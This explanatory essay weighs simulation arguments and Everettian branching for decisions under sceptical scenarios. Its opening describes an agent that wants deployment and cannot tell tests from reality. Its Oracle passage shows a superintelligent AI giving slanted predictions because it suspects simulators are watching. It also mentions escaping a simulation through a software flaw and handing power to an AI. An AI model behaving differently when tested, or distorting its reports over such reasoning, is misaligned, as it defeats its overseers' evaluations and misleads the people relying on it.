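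A tester can exploit the same uncertainty. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a simulator that runs an agent repeatedly and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten has about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten tests, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of passing fifty. If the agent wants to be deployed and cannot tell the tests from the real world, it has to behave well most of the time in the real world too.

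## Simulation: how likely it is and what it would change

An agent in such a test knows that somebody is simulating it. The walker with the umbrella doesn't know whether she is simulated, but some philosophers put the chance of living in a simulation at a quarter or a third. She should therefore ask whether the scenario is improbable before she ignores it on that ground.

### Bostrom's three possibilities

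Bostrom's argument of 2003 concerns ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation simulates people like its own forebears. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. A civilisation with such computers could create far more simulated people than ever lived outside simulations. As Harris explains in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

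1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches this "posthuman" stage.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If the first two are false, most people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Bostrom then applies a principle similar to Elga's indifference principle. If 99 of every 100 people with experiences like the walker's live in simulations, and she has no other evidence about whether she does, her credence that she lives in one should be 0.99.

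Bostrom does not say that the first two are false. According to Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, he recommends splitting one's confidence between the three, which gives the simulation about 1/3. David Chalmers puts it at about 25 per cent, as Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*. David Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that he is probably in a simulation. (The Solomonoff prior is a formal rule for making predictions that favours simple explanations.)

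Schwitzgebel's *1% Skepticism* (2014) gives a far lower figure, about 0.1 per cent, but only for simulations so small or unstable that a large share of everyday beliefs would be false in them. Chalmers has argued that in a large, stable simulation, cups and houses would still exist and people could still depend on them, though they would be made of something unexpected.

### Thomas's argument from an expected ratio

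Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, points out that it is hard to get evidence that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. If the walker lives in a simulation, she has never observed the world outside it, and that world need not resemble hers. She could count the simulations that people in her own world run, but she would learn little from this about how many unsimulated people there are.

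Thomas therefore begins by supposing that she is not in a simulation. Her evidence about computers and history then describes the real world, and she can use it to estimate how many simulated people there are for each unsimulated one. He counts only people who live on something like twenty-first-century Earth. If all she knew was that she was one of these people and that the ratio was *r*, the odds that she was simulated would be *r* to 1. Thomas proves from this that, as long as the rest of her evidence is irrelevant,

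odds that she is simulated ≥ expected ratio, supposing that she is not.

In his example, the supposition leaves a probability of 0.9 that there are no simulated people and 0.1 that there are 100 for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Let *g* be the probability that she is an unsimulated person in the world with simulations. The probability that she is an unsimulated person in the world without them is nine times as great, or 9*g*. The probability that she is simulated is 100*g*, because there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The odds that she is simulated are therefore 100*g* to 10*g*, or ten to one.

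So she should think she is probably simulated, although she would think there were probably no simulations if she were sure she was not in one. This conclusion can hold even if the probability of many simulations is much smaller than 0.1, provided they would contain enough people. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion simulated people for each unsimulated one gives an expected ratio of a million simulated people to one unsimulated person.

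The conclusion depends on what the 0.1 stands for. Suppose it is the walker's credence in the world with simulations before she supposes anything about whether she is simulated. If she then divides it among the people in that world, her credence that she is simulated is 0.1 × 100/101, or about 0.099. If she supposes that she is not simulated, her credence that there are any simulations falls to about 0.0011, and the expected ratio falls from 10 to about 0.11. Thomas's theorem still holds, but it no longer gives her a reason to think she is probably simulated.

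Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, gives a reply of this kind. He thinks Thomas has found a real constraint on people's credences, but that they need not accept a high expected ratio on the supposition that they are unsimulated. He bases this on a distinction between two types of simulation argument. Type 1 arguments treat certain empirical claims, such as claims about the computing power of advanced civilisations, as very likely. Type 2 arguments don't rely on such claims. They concern only what we should think if most observers of a certain sort are simulated and we are observers of that sort, and they rest on the claim that the rest of our evidence is then about equally likely whether we are simulated or not.

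Suppose the walker's umbrella is green, and she believes that her descendants will run many simulations but none that include her green umbrella. She could argue that she is therefore not in one of them. A defender of the Type 2 argument can reply that, before she looked at the umbrella, she had no more reason to expect a green one outside the simulations than inside them. So she should take a world in which the green umbrella is in a simulation as seriously as the one she first imagined.

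Carlsmith prefers Type 2 arguments because they do not require people to rely on science while doubting it. But these arguments only rule out believing both that most people like us are simulated and that we are not. Someone who thinks it unlikely that there are so many simulated people can also think it unlikely that they are one.

### Whether a person may be confident that she is not simulated

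In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) objects to inferring a credence from a proportion. His character Rat knows that more than 90 per cent of people like her are simulated. She also stubbed her toe last night while watching baseball, drinking beer and thinking about Bostrom's argument, an experience that almost nobody else has had. Weatherson defines a "suman" as a human who has had this experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Because the experience is so rare, nearly all simulated people are sumans, and sumans make up more than 85 per cent of people like Rat.

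If Rat matches her credences to both proportions, she will be more than 90 per cent confident that she is simulated and more than 85 per cent confident that she is a suman. A simulated suman has never had the experience, so she would have to be at least 75 per cent confident that she never had it, even though she knows that she did.

So the rule cannot apply to every property that a person is unsure about. Weatherson finds no formal way to restrict it so that it applies to "simulated" but not to "suman". He also thinks that a person who has no reason to believe that her evidence favours being human does not thereby have a reason to believe that it doesn't. He concludes that a person who knows that most people like her are simulated may still, but need not, be very confident that she is human.

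Her evidence might even rule out that she is simulated, if it includes the fact that light is irritating her eyes and if simulated eyes are not eyes. Chalmers has replied that in a rich enough simulation, "eyes" would refer to the organs people there see with, so a simulated person who said that she had eyes would be right.

Thomas considers a harder example, in which an unsimulated person may know that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would find it easier to simulate a small inhabited region and make the rest look real, so this knowledge would be evidence against being simulated. Thomas tentatively answers that she may be unable to know this, because if his expected ratio is high, most people who see what she sees are simulated. Even if she can, he thinks it may be reasonable for her to give up the belief.

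Two other critics say the argument undermines itself. Birch (2013), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, objects that it relies on our evidence about the physical limits of computing while casting doubt on other evidence that seems just as good, such as the evidence that we have human hands. Lyle Crawford argues that belief in the conclusion is unstable, because a simulated person would have much less reason to believe the premises. Thomas's version is less vulnerable to both objections, because it uses the evidence about computers only on the supposition that we are not simulated.

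Godfrey-Smith does not take the possibility seriously at all. He asks why anybody would simulate large numbers of whole lives. Researchers could usually make do with much smaller simulations, and people who did it for fun would have to be rather sadistic, given how much suffering there is in our world. Farming humans for electricity, as the machines do in *The Matrix*, makes no sense, because feeding people takes more energy than they produce.

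He also doubts that experiences like ours can occur in computers. He would bet on a theory of the brain, drawing on research on flies, in which nerve impulses and slow electrical rhythms across many cells affect each other, and small differences in timing matter. A computer can calculate what these rhythms would do without having any itself. If a conscious simulation needs living tissue or something close to it, simulating large numbers of people would take a lot of resources.

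A defender of the simulation argument could account for these doubts by lowering the expected number of simulated people. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that computers can be conscious and, if they can, a 1 per cent chance that somebody will use them to create a million simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is still 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100. Godfrey-Smith thinks the doubts weaken the argument more than this, because it was supposed to show that our own scientific picture predicts the simulations, and it loses much of its force whenever a defender has to answer "who knows?" The figure of 100 is only as good as the two figures of 1 per cent, which are not estimates if someone chose them because zero seemed dogmatic.

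Godfrey-Smith adds that people who suspect they are in a simulation should also doubt their memories, including their memory of the argument's earlier steps. This doubt would leave them very little to reason from. In the film *Dark City*, aliens rearrange everyone's memories about once a day, and he thinks simulators would be as likely to do this as anything else.

### Schwitzgebel's grounds for a small doubt

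Schwitzgebel gives non-zero credence to several sceptical scenarios, but only where he can give a reason to consider them. He is about 99 per cent confident that the world is roughly as it seems. He gives the remaining 1 per cent or so to all radically sceptical scenarios together, which he defines as those in which a large chunk of the beliefs we take for granted is false.

Dreaming is the most familiar skeptical scenario. Schwitzgebel thinks he is awake because he senses a detailed, stable world that fits his memories, while dreams seem sketchier to him. But respectable researchers hold that dreams can be indistinguishable from waking life. He gives a 20 per cent credence to being wrong about dreams in general and, if he is wrong, another 20 per cent to often having dreams as ordinary as an afternoon in his office. His credence that he often has such dreams is therefore 4 per cent. He multiplies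 this by 5 per cent, because most such experiences would probably still occur while he was awake, and then halves it twice for philosophical doubts. This leaves a 0.05 per cent credence that he is dreaming now, which he rounds to about 0.1 per cent.

He reaches a similar figure for small or unstable simulations. The figure depends on the universe containing many simulated people, on his being one of them, and on his simulation being, say, a single room or only a few minutes old. He sees no good reason to assume that simulators would prefer large, lasting worlds. They might find it just as easy to copy ready-made people into brief experiments.

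Schwitzgebel assigns another 0.1 per cent probability to cosmological scenarios. Physics allows a tiny chance that random motion will assemble a duplicate of a person, memories included, out of disorganised matter. Almost all such "Boltzmann brains" would vanish at once, and whether they outnumber ordinary people depends on unsettled questions about the size and future of the universe. Schwitzgebel includes careless or malicious creators in the same category. He also reserves a small probability, which he calls wildcard scepticism, for scenarios he has overlooked or underrated.

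By contrast, he gives less than 0.0001 per cent to the hypothesis that aliens put his brain in a vat last night, which is possible but which he has no evidence for. Regularity would only require him to give both the aliens and the dream a probability above zero. His distinction between grounded doubt and bare possibility gives him a reason to treat the dream as at least a thousand times more probable than the aliens.

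Schwitzgebel answers the objection that these grounds defeat themselves because a dreaming man's views about dreams are unreliable. He imagines a person who knows the outside world only through video feeds, which now show evidence that the feeds are faulty. She should trust the feeds less, rather than dismiss the evidence because it came from them. He agrees that more than 50 per cent confidence in one particular sceptical scenario would probably be unstable. A 1 per cent credence spread over many scenarios does not have this problem.

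### What a one per cent doubt changes

During the time he was revising the section on dreams, Schwitzgebel jumped and tried to fly as he walked across an empty campus to a library. He estimates that his credence in dreaming had risen to about 0.3 per cent, and he gives himself a 50 per cent chance of flying if he was dreaming. He assigns 100 points to flying, −0.1 to failing while awake, −1.05 to failing in a dream, and −1 to walking on in a dream. Jumping then has an expected value of about 0.05, compared with −0.003 for walking on.

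The jump is worthwhile only if his credence that he is dreaming is at least 0.2 per cent, so his more usual 0.1 per cent would not have been enough, and a few onlookers might have made it too embarrassing. He also considers the objection that a god might damn him for trying to fly. Nothing supports this hypothesis, and the equally unsupported hypothesis that a god rewards people for trying offsets it. Nothing similarly offsets the possibility that he is dreaming, because flying is more fun than walking and he loses almost nothing by trying if he turns out to be awake.

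As his plane descended through fog into New York, Schwitzgebel put his chance of dying in a crash at about one in a million. He then reflected that his chance of dying that day because he was in a short-lived simulation was at least ten times as high. But he could do nothing about either risk, so the larger one was no more relevant to his choices than the smaller. He remembers being neither alarmed nor comforted.

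Someone strapped down for execution might try to turn the executioner into a dog, in case it is a dream, as long as trying does not distract him from a real chance of escape. Schwitzgebel has also stopped calling himself an atheist, partly because the managers of a simulation would have powers that he associates with gods. He need not think the probability that any god exists is higher than 2 per cent. The change affects his beliefs more than his actions.

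He is least comfortable applying his doubts to other people. Telling his sick father that he has a 99.8 per cent chance of existing would risk hurting someone who almost certainly does exist. He would rather invite others to doubt the world with him.

### Worlds that may end early

In Schwitzgebel's garden example, a small chance of a sceptical scenario breaks a tie between two options. He was undecided between reading Borges and weeding. Reading was worth 2 points at once and 1 later, and weeding −1 at once and 4 later, so both came to 3. He then allowed for a 1 per cent chance of a sceptical scenario in which the later benefits had an even chance of never arriving. This lowered reading to 2.995 and weeding to 2.98, so he chose to read.

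The calculation multiplies every long-term benefit by 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. This changes the decision only when the options are already almost equal, and Schwitzgebel does not think it would justify spending his retirement savings on a night in Las Vegas. Someone with Bostrom's credence of 1/3 who thought half of all simulations would end soon would multiply by 5/6 instead, which could affect how much she saves.

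However, the reduction applies only once, unlike an annual interest rate. If the walker gives a 1 per cent probability to being in a simulation that will end within a year, she should value everything after that year at 99 per cent of what she otherwise would. Once the year has passed, she can drop the hypothesis instead of taking off another 1 per cent.

Simulators might reward people for weeding or for reading, and these possibilities roughly cancel. The possibility that the simulation ends early is harder to cancel, because it removes long-term benefits without adding any. The best candidate for offsetting it is the possibility that people could outlast the simulation. Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that universes with much more computing power than ours may contain simulations of our universe, and that we may be able to leave some of them, for instance by exploiting a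 software flaw. If so, long-term plans could be worth more than they seem. But nobody has shown that this gain equals the loss from an early end, and a plan to escape would be quite different from an ordinary savings plan.

The possibility of being simulated matters more to people whose main aim is to influence the distant future. As Carlsmith explains, a civilisation that fills much of the universe would take enormous computing power to simulate, so simulated people are much less likely to have such a future ahead of them. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, considers a partly offsetting effect. Simulations that need little computing power may leave each copy of a person with little influence, but there may be many more copies.

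### Greene on experiments that might end the world

Greene argues that if we live in a simulation, running ancestor simulations might make it more likely to end early. If simulated people run their own simulations, and the people in those do the same, the demands on the original computer may grow without limit. Programmers today usually stop a runaway program. Simulators could instead change the laws of physics or people's desires so that nobody built such computers, but this would spoil the results of a historical experiment.

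Greene illustrates the risk with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that simulates her past life millions of times. The program shuts down any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Running the program is worth 1 point to her if she is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0. If *t* is the probability that running the program will end her life, the expected value of running it is (1 − *t*) − *t* = 1 − 2*t*, so she should run it only if *t* is below 1/2.

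But *t* depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to run the program, she should assume that the original Margaret ran it for the same reasons, and she is almost certainly simulated. If she expects to leave it alone, the original probably did too. If so, there are no simulations, and she could safely run it. Under evidential decision theory, she should not run it. On some versions of causal decision theory, she never reaches a stable answer, because each choice looks worse as she becomes more confident that she will make it. Greene thinks she should leave the program alone.

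Real scientists would be far less certain of the punishment but would have more to lose. If the end of the world is a million times as bad as the experiment is good, they should not run it when *t* is above about one in a million. Greene notes that scientists already reason this way about particle colliders and would not run one with even a 0.001 per cent risk of disaster unless the benefits were extreme.

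The simulators might move everyone to paradise before switching off the machine. Greene considers this similar to speculative theology unless someone finds evidence for it. The possibility of a shutdown is also speculative, but it has some basis in how people run computers now, so the two possibilities do not cancel out.

Bostrom and Greene think that people who are about to run ancestor simulations should become more confident that they live in one. Thomas has a more substantial reply, which is that most simulations probably contain no simulations themselves, so finding many in one's own world may be evidence against being simulated. Suppose the real world runs 100 simulations, each of which runs 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, only 101 contain simulations, and one of those is the real one. If someone learned that her world contained simulations, her chance of being simulated would fall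 from about 99.99 to about 99 per cent, which is not enough to remove Greene's worry.

The risk concerns very few decisions. Greene extends the argument to experiments designed to test whether we live in a simulation, such as a proposed search for irregularities in cosmic rays, but most people will never run one. The walker's taking her umbrella would not noticeably add to the simulators' workload.

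### Living the same life again

Simulators could also run the same life more than once. In *Recurrence, Rational Choice, and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Simon Goldstein and a co-author argue that the simulation hypothesis makes it more likely that we will be reborn to live our lives again. They show that one kind of recurrence affects choices if and only if a person's preferences between acts could change when all the outcomes are multiplied by the same number.

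Suppose a man can have 40 good years for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of 100 or none. If he values each year equally, the gamble is worth 50 and the certain option 40, so he gambles. If he will live the result twice, both values double, to 100 and 80, so the recurrence doesn't change his choice.

It would not cancel out if he placed no value on good years beyond the hundredth. If he lived once, he would still gamble, because the gamble would be worth 50 and the certain option 40. If he lived twice, the certain option would give him 80 years and the gamble an even chance of 200, which he values at only 100. The gamble would still be worth 50, so he should take the certain 80. If he is unsure whether he will recur, he should take the certain option when the probability of recurring is above 1/4, because gambling loses him 30 points if he recurs and gains him 10 if he does not.

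Risk aversion alone does not make recurrence matter. If the man's utility were the square root of his good years, he would prefer the certain 40 years, and doubling both options would multiply both utilities by √2 and leave his preference unchanged. Goldstein and the co-author also argue that recurrence can matter to people who do not survive it, so denying that the person in the second run is the same person is not enough to dismiss the problem.

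### Cheap simulations and small stakes

Simulators might also want to influence people outside their simulations. Matolcsi imagines a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity asks it whether the President will, ten years from now, approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to their demands. By any ordinary calculation, war is more likely to earn the President's approval.

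The Oracle reasons that a short simulation of an Oracle at such a moment would take little computing power, so there may be millions of them for every real case. It guesses that the simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. Such simulators would show a simulated Oracle an approving President only if it advised giving in. The Oracle decides that it is probably in one of these simulations and predicts that the President will approve giving in. If it is the real Oracle, humanity has lost territory because of simulations that never interacted with the real world.

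Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities instead of expected values. Suppose the Oracle is 99 per cent confident that it is simulated. Suppose also that giving in is better by 1 point in a simulation, where little depends on the decision, and that war is better by 1,000 points in reality. War then has the higher expected value, by about 9 points.

| Where the Oracle is | Credence | Points at stake | Credence × points |
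|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulation | 0.99 | 1 for giving in | 0.99 |
| In reality | 0.01 | 1,000 for war | 10 |

War is better by about 9 points, even though the Oracle is almost certain that it is in a place where giving in is right. The unlikely scenario here is ordinary reality, and an agent that ignored it for being unlikely would wrongly give in.

One can also add up the results across all the Oracles. Suppose there are 99 simulated Oracles and one real one, and all give the same advice. Giving in would gain 99 points in the simulations and lose 1,000 in reality, for a total of −901. Without the simulations, the total would have been −1,000. The simulators raised the Oracle's credence that it is simulated from 0 to 99 per cent, but they changed the total by only about a tenth. To reverse the decision, they would need more than 1,000 simulations of this kind, or fewer with more at stake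 in each.

Matolcsi applies this to his own life and thinks he may well be in a brief simulation of someone writing about simulations. He thinks a message of thanks may soon appear in the sky before the simulation ends. But he would turn down a $100 bet that the message will appear, since the money would be worthless if he won. He recommends against letting such arguments change how one lives.

The protection depends on the agent having little at stake inside the simulation. Matolcsi accepts that some simulations may be large and that simulators could offer rewards outside them. In the comments on his post, he says that an agent who responds to a real offer like this is making a fair deal rather than falling for a trick. Simulators can also raise the stakes with threats, as the Philosophy Defense Force does by threatening to torture Dup.

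Selfish agents are especially easy to influence. If the Oracle's advice affected only its own comfort, it might have 1 point at stake in either place, and the 99 per cent credence would determine its choice. Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for selfish people, and suspects that the naive idea of selfishness is incoherent.

In 2010, Wei Dai gave similar advice to people who care about their effect on the world. He suggested that a person should think of himself as all of his copies at once and decide for all of them. That person could still act mostly as if the copy in the real world were the only one, if that copy's choices had the most far-reaching effects. Fifteen years later, Dai gave his influence through simulated copies about the same weight as his influence in unsimulated universes. In the Oracle example, the two kinds of influence would have about equal weight if the stakes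 in reality fell from 1,000 points to 99.

He gives four reasons. First, other universes may have far more computing power than ours, and so more simulations of him. Second, simulators may have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors. Third, he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of advanced AI badly, so he can hope to achieve less in the real world. Fourth, he has been unusually lucky, which seems to him more likely in a simulation. The fourth reason is probably the weakest. Thomas, following Bostrom, regards the idea that simulators prefer interesting lives as speculative and at best weak evidence.

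Wei Dai now writes for possible simulators as an extra audience. They might dislike what he writes, but he has some reason to expect that people who simulate philosophers want to read philosophy, and writing for them takes him little extra effort.

One of Matolcsi's commenters argues that people can ignore simulators because, without evidence, the simulators are as likely to want one thing as its opposite. This argument works for arbitrary wishes, such as wishes about umbrellas. Matolcsi replies that all simulators would want people to hand over power to an AI that works out what simulators want and then serves them. Another commenter doubts that any amount of computing could reveal what simulators want. If Matolcsi is right, the simulators' possible wishes do not cancel out when an agent decides whether to hand over power, and the agent has to compare what the simulators could offer with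 what it would give up in the real world.

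## Branching: when a scenario can be certain and still make no difference

The walker can reasonably doubt that anyone is simulating her. But if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, she divides into successors all the time, whether or not anybody runs an experiment. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, puts the rate at trillions of times per second at least, though he adds that any figure is arbitrary. An agent that accepts the interpretation cannot dismiss branching as rare, but it can still ask whether branching gives it any reason to act differently.

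### One measurement, two successors

Suppose a physicist measures a particle's spin, which can come out "up" or "down". Before the measurement, the particle is in a superposition, a combination of an up state and a down state. Each state has an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude's size gives the state's weight. Say the weights are 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. Under the Born rule, these weights are the probabilities of the two results, so if the physicist repeats the experiment many times, about nine results in ten will be up.

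*The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (Wallace 2026) argues that physicists now treat measurement as one more physical process, so the equation that governs the particle also governs the device and the person reading it. The measurement then leaves a combination of two larger parts. One contains a device reading "up" and a physicist who has seen that result, and the other contains a device reading "down" and a physicist who has seen that. Countless nearby particles carry traces of the result, which stops the two parts from noticeably affecting each other. Physicists call this decoherence. Everettians, who follow the physicist Hugh Everett in taking the equation literally, call the parts branches.

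The weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, but their meaning is no longer clear. In a single world, 0.1 was the chance that down would happen. With branching, both results happen, and the physicist who sees down is as real as the one who sees up. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) describes recovering probability as a research project that Everettians have approached from several directions. In practice, somebody about to branch has to decide how much to care about the successor in the branch with weight 0.1.

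### Why weights might work like probabilities

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational agent who expects to branch must choose as if the weights were probabilities. Wallace turned this into a formal proof, in which three axioms about preferences do most of the work:

- State supervenience: the agent's preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
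- Branching indifference: the agent does not care about branching as such. If a measurement would give it more successors without changing any of their rewards, it does not mind whether the measurement takes place.
- Diachronic consistency: if all its successors will prefer one continuation to another, the agent prefers that continuation now.

An agent can bet on a measurement whose two outcomes, up and down, have equal weight. One bet pays on up and the other pays the same amount on down. After the payment, the agent's successors destroy every record of the result and keep only the money. Both bets then lead to the same physical state, with a richer successor in one branch and a poorer one in another branch of equal weight, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Destroying the records may cause further branching, but the successors do not mind that, so the agent must also be indifferent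 between the bets when the records are kept.

Suppose that a bet pays on an outcome with a weight of 2/3. A successor who has won can make another measurement that divides the winning branch into two, each with a weight of 1/3. Branching indifference implies that the successor does not mind this division. There are now three branches of equal weight, two of them with the money, as if the agent had bet on two out of three equally weighted outcomes. In the same way, a winning branch with a weight of 0.9 can be divided into nine branches of 0.1, alongside one losing branch of 0.1. Wallace extends this reasoning to all weights and rewards, and concludes that the agent must maximise its average utility across branches, weighted by branch weight.

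If he is right, the walker doesn't need to change her calculation. He thinks that chaotic systems are probably the main source of branching, so suppose that the 0.3 for rain is the total weight of the branches in which it rains. Taking the umbrella is still worth 8 points and leaving it 7, as when she thought there was only one world. Even if she became certain of the many-worlds interpretation, she would still take the umbrella for the same reason.

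Wallace defends branching indifference mainly on practical grounds. Nobody can control branching, and the number of branches depends on how finely one chooses to divide the quantum state, so a person who cared about the number could not act on that preference. He defends diachronic consistency by arguing that plans take time to carry out. A person may sometimes be in conflict with her later self, as when she sensibly asks a friend not to let her order a third glass of wine, but if this happened trillions of times a second, she could not plan at all.

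### A bet valued by weight and by number

The obvious alternative to weighting branches is to count them all equally. Suppose a bet on the physicist's measurement gains 2 points if the result is up, which has a weight of 0.9, and loses 1 point if it is down. After the bet is settled, another event divides the down branch into 1,000 branches, each with a weight of 0.0001.

| How the agent values the bet | Before the later division | After the later division |
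|---|---|---|
| Weighted by branch | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Average over branches, counted equally | 0.5 | −0.997 |
| Total over branches, counted equally | 1 | −998 |

The weighted value stays the same because the thousand new branches share the old weight of 0.1. An agent that counts branches likes the bet at first, but would refuse it if it knew about the later division, even though the division changes nobody's winnings. Such an agent would also want the winner of a bet to make an extra measurement that gains her nothing. In Wallace's example, a bet pays *r* in one of two branches, so someone who counts branches values it at *r*/2. If the winner will then measure something else, two of three branches contain the prize and the value rises to 2*r*/3.

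These sums also assume a definite number of branches. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) accepts that the old way of counting fails for this reason, and proposes counting only pieces of equal amplitude. Dividing the example into pieces that each have a weight of 0.0001 gives 9,000 with up and 1,000 with down. Finer pieces would change both numbers but leave the ratio at nine to one, which matches the weights.

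### Sebens and Carroll on where the observer is

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, derive the Born rule through beliefs instead of preferences. In a typical device, decoherence takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so the branches almost always separate before the observer has taken in the result. In that interval, each successor can wonder which branch she is in, like Vaidman's experimenter before he opens his eyes.

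Elga's indifference principle seems to recommend equal credence in every branch. Sebens and Carroll test this with an example in which Alice's device has measured a particle, with equal weights for up and down. Alice has not looked at the result, so if she counts branches, her credence in down is 1/2. Bob then measures a second particle on the other side of the laboratory, but only in the up branch, which divides that branch in two. If Alice counts branches now, her credence in down drops to 1/3, although nothing has happened to her, her particle or her device.

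Sebens and Carroll think Bob's activities should not affect her credence. Their separability principle is that an observer's credence in being a particular one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on anything in the environment that does not affect those observers. They use two displays to derive the Born rule for equal weights. In one branch, the first display shows a heart and the second a club, and in the other they show a diamond and a spade. Rewiring the second display would pair the heart with the spade and the diamond with the club.

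The rewiring does not affect the first display, so the credence in the heart stays the same. The second display still shows a club in one branch and a spade in the other, with equal weights, so the credence in the spade stays the same too. After the rewiring, the heart and the spade are in the same branch and must have equal credence. They must therefore also have had equal credence when they were in different branches, which makes it 1/2 each. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the rewiring would have changed the spade's weight from 0.1 to 0.9, so we could not infer that its credence stays the same. Unequal weights have to be divided into equal pieces first, as in Wallace's proof.

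A stronger version of the principle matches Elga's view of ordinary duplicates, but it treats copying very differently from branching. In the betting example, a successor who has not looked should have a credence of 0.9 in up, even after the down branch divides into 1,000, because the successors there share that branch's weight of 0.1. If a machine in the down branch instead made copies until 1,000 people there were in her state, each of them would count with the branch's full weight of 0.1, for a total of 100. Her credence in up would then be 0.9/100.9, or less than 1 per cent.

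Getting from these credences to a choice made before the measurement takes another step. Sebens and Carroll imagine offering Alice a bet that costs $20 and pays $50 on down. Each successor who has not looked has a credence of 1/2 in winning $30 and 1/2 in losing $20, so she will be glad if Alice accepted. They admit that this requires each successor to care only about her own branch. If the successors care instead about their average wealth, with each counted equally, the bet is worth $5 before Bob's measurement and about −$3.33 after it. They also admit that the requirement that Alice choose as her successors will wish she had still needs justification.

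### Kent's simulated universes

In *One world versus many*, Kent (2013) asks why an agent should care about the weights at all. He imagines advanced beings who run simulated universes containing a machine with a red button. When somebody presses it, the beings delete that universe and start two successors, one with a 0 on the machine's tape and one with a 1. They also write a number *p* in the sky of one successor and 1 − *p* in the sky of the other. The inhabitants could bet consistently as if these numbers were probabilities, but the numbers give no one a reason to care more about one successor than the other.

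In a different version, the beings secretly run three identical simulations with a 0 for every one with a 1. A weight of 3/4 for the 0 outcome would then make sense, because it would be the share of simulated people who see a 0. Kent thinks that quantum weights, on their own, might not measure anything.

An Everettian can reply that a weight is part of the physical state, not a label added to a finished world. Swapping rewards in Wallace's proof produces the same state only when the weights are equal, so the weights make a difference that the numbers in the sky do not. The simulated people also have an obvious alternative to betting by weight, since they can count universes. Kent removes that alternative in another version, in which the number of successors varies at the beings' whim and the inhabitants know only the weights. Betting by weight may then be the only consistent policy available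 to them, but he says that this doesn't make it rationally compelling. Wallace can answer that these people are ignorant of a number that exists, while in quantum mechanics there is no such number to know. That is a good answer to someone who wants to count branches, but it gives no positive reason to care in proportion to weight.

Kent also suggests that an agent might count its successors by their distinct memories. In the betting example, the agent then has two successors if nobody in the down branch looks at the later result, but 1,001 if somebody there reads a dial showing which of the 1,000 outcomes occurred. Distant events would no longer affect the count, but reading the dial could still turn a good bet into a bad one. The agent would also have to decide how different two memories must be to count separately.

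Kent rejects diachronic consistency as a strict requirement, because people's values change in ways they can't predict. One of his examples is an agent that judges an act by its median outcome, the one with half the weight on either side. Someone offers this agent money for standing in a radiation field that kills it with a weight of 0.001 each second. It will accept for one second, and then for the next, but it will refuse if it must decide about a whole hour at once, because its surviving successors would have a total weight of only about 0.03. Kent grants this is awkward, but thinks the policy is defensible once the agent has fixed the period over which it decides.

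He also objects that Wallace requires a complete ranking of acts although the weights are slightly vague. This is a problem for a proof of an exact rule, but it seldom matters to someone making a choice. If the weight of up were 0.8999 instead of 0.9, the bet in the table would be worth 1.6997 points instead of 1.7. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, worries that the proof may be circular because the account of decoherence already relies on the Born rule. An Everettian could reply that weights enter there only as a measure of how much the branches disturb each other, but Mandolesi doubts whether they can play that role without already being probabilities.

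### Price on the successor who loses

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, imagines losing his right leg to a shark. A hospital offers to replace it, and he is willing to accept a small risk that the operation will go wrong. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take a leg from the copy and attach it to him, leaving a legless twin in another ward. He no longer likes the offer, and he would not feel better if told that the other ward was in a branch of very low weight.

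Price says that in a single world he can disregard the unlucky patient because he is confident that no such patient will exist. An Everettian knows that the patient will exist, so she needs some other reason, with the same effect, to give his suffering little consideration. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, Hilary Greaves treats the problem as one of rational action for an agent who accepts many worlds. She proposes using a branch's weight as a "caring measure" of how much each successor matters. Price replies that this describes the role the weight would have to play without explaining why it should play it.

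Price thinks the choice resembles a problem of distributive justice. A parent could leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The unequal will leaves no child with less, but many people would think it worse. Greaves objects that the people in a distribution problem are different people, whereas all the successors are the agent. But Price points out that decision theory depends on what the agent cares about when choosing, and a parent writing a will can care about things they won't live to experience.

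Wallace's reply to many such cases is that an agent troubled by the legless successor can assign that outcome a much lower utility and still average by weight. An agent that goes further and refuses to accept any weight of terrible suffering for any gain violates continuity, the axiom that small enough changes to two acts do not reverse a preference between them. The refusal would also be hard to live by. *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) notes that an observer's futures include bizarre "quantum accidents" of extremely low weight, such as a smartphone turning into the likeness of a salamander. If horrors occur at some tiny weight whatever the agent does, refusing to accept any of them rules out every act.

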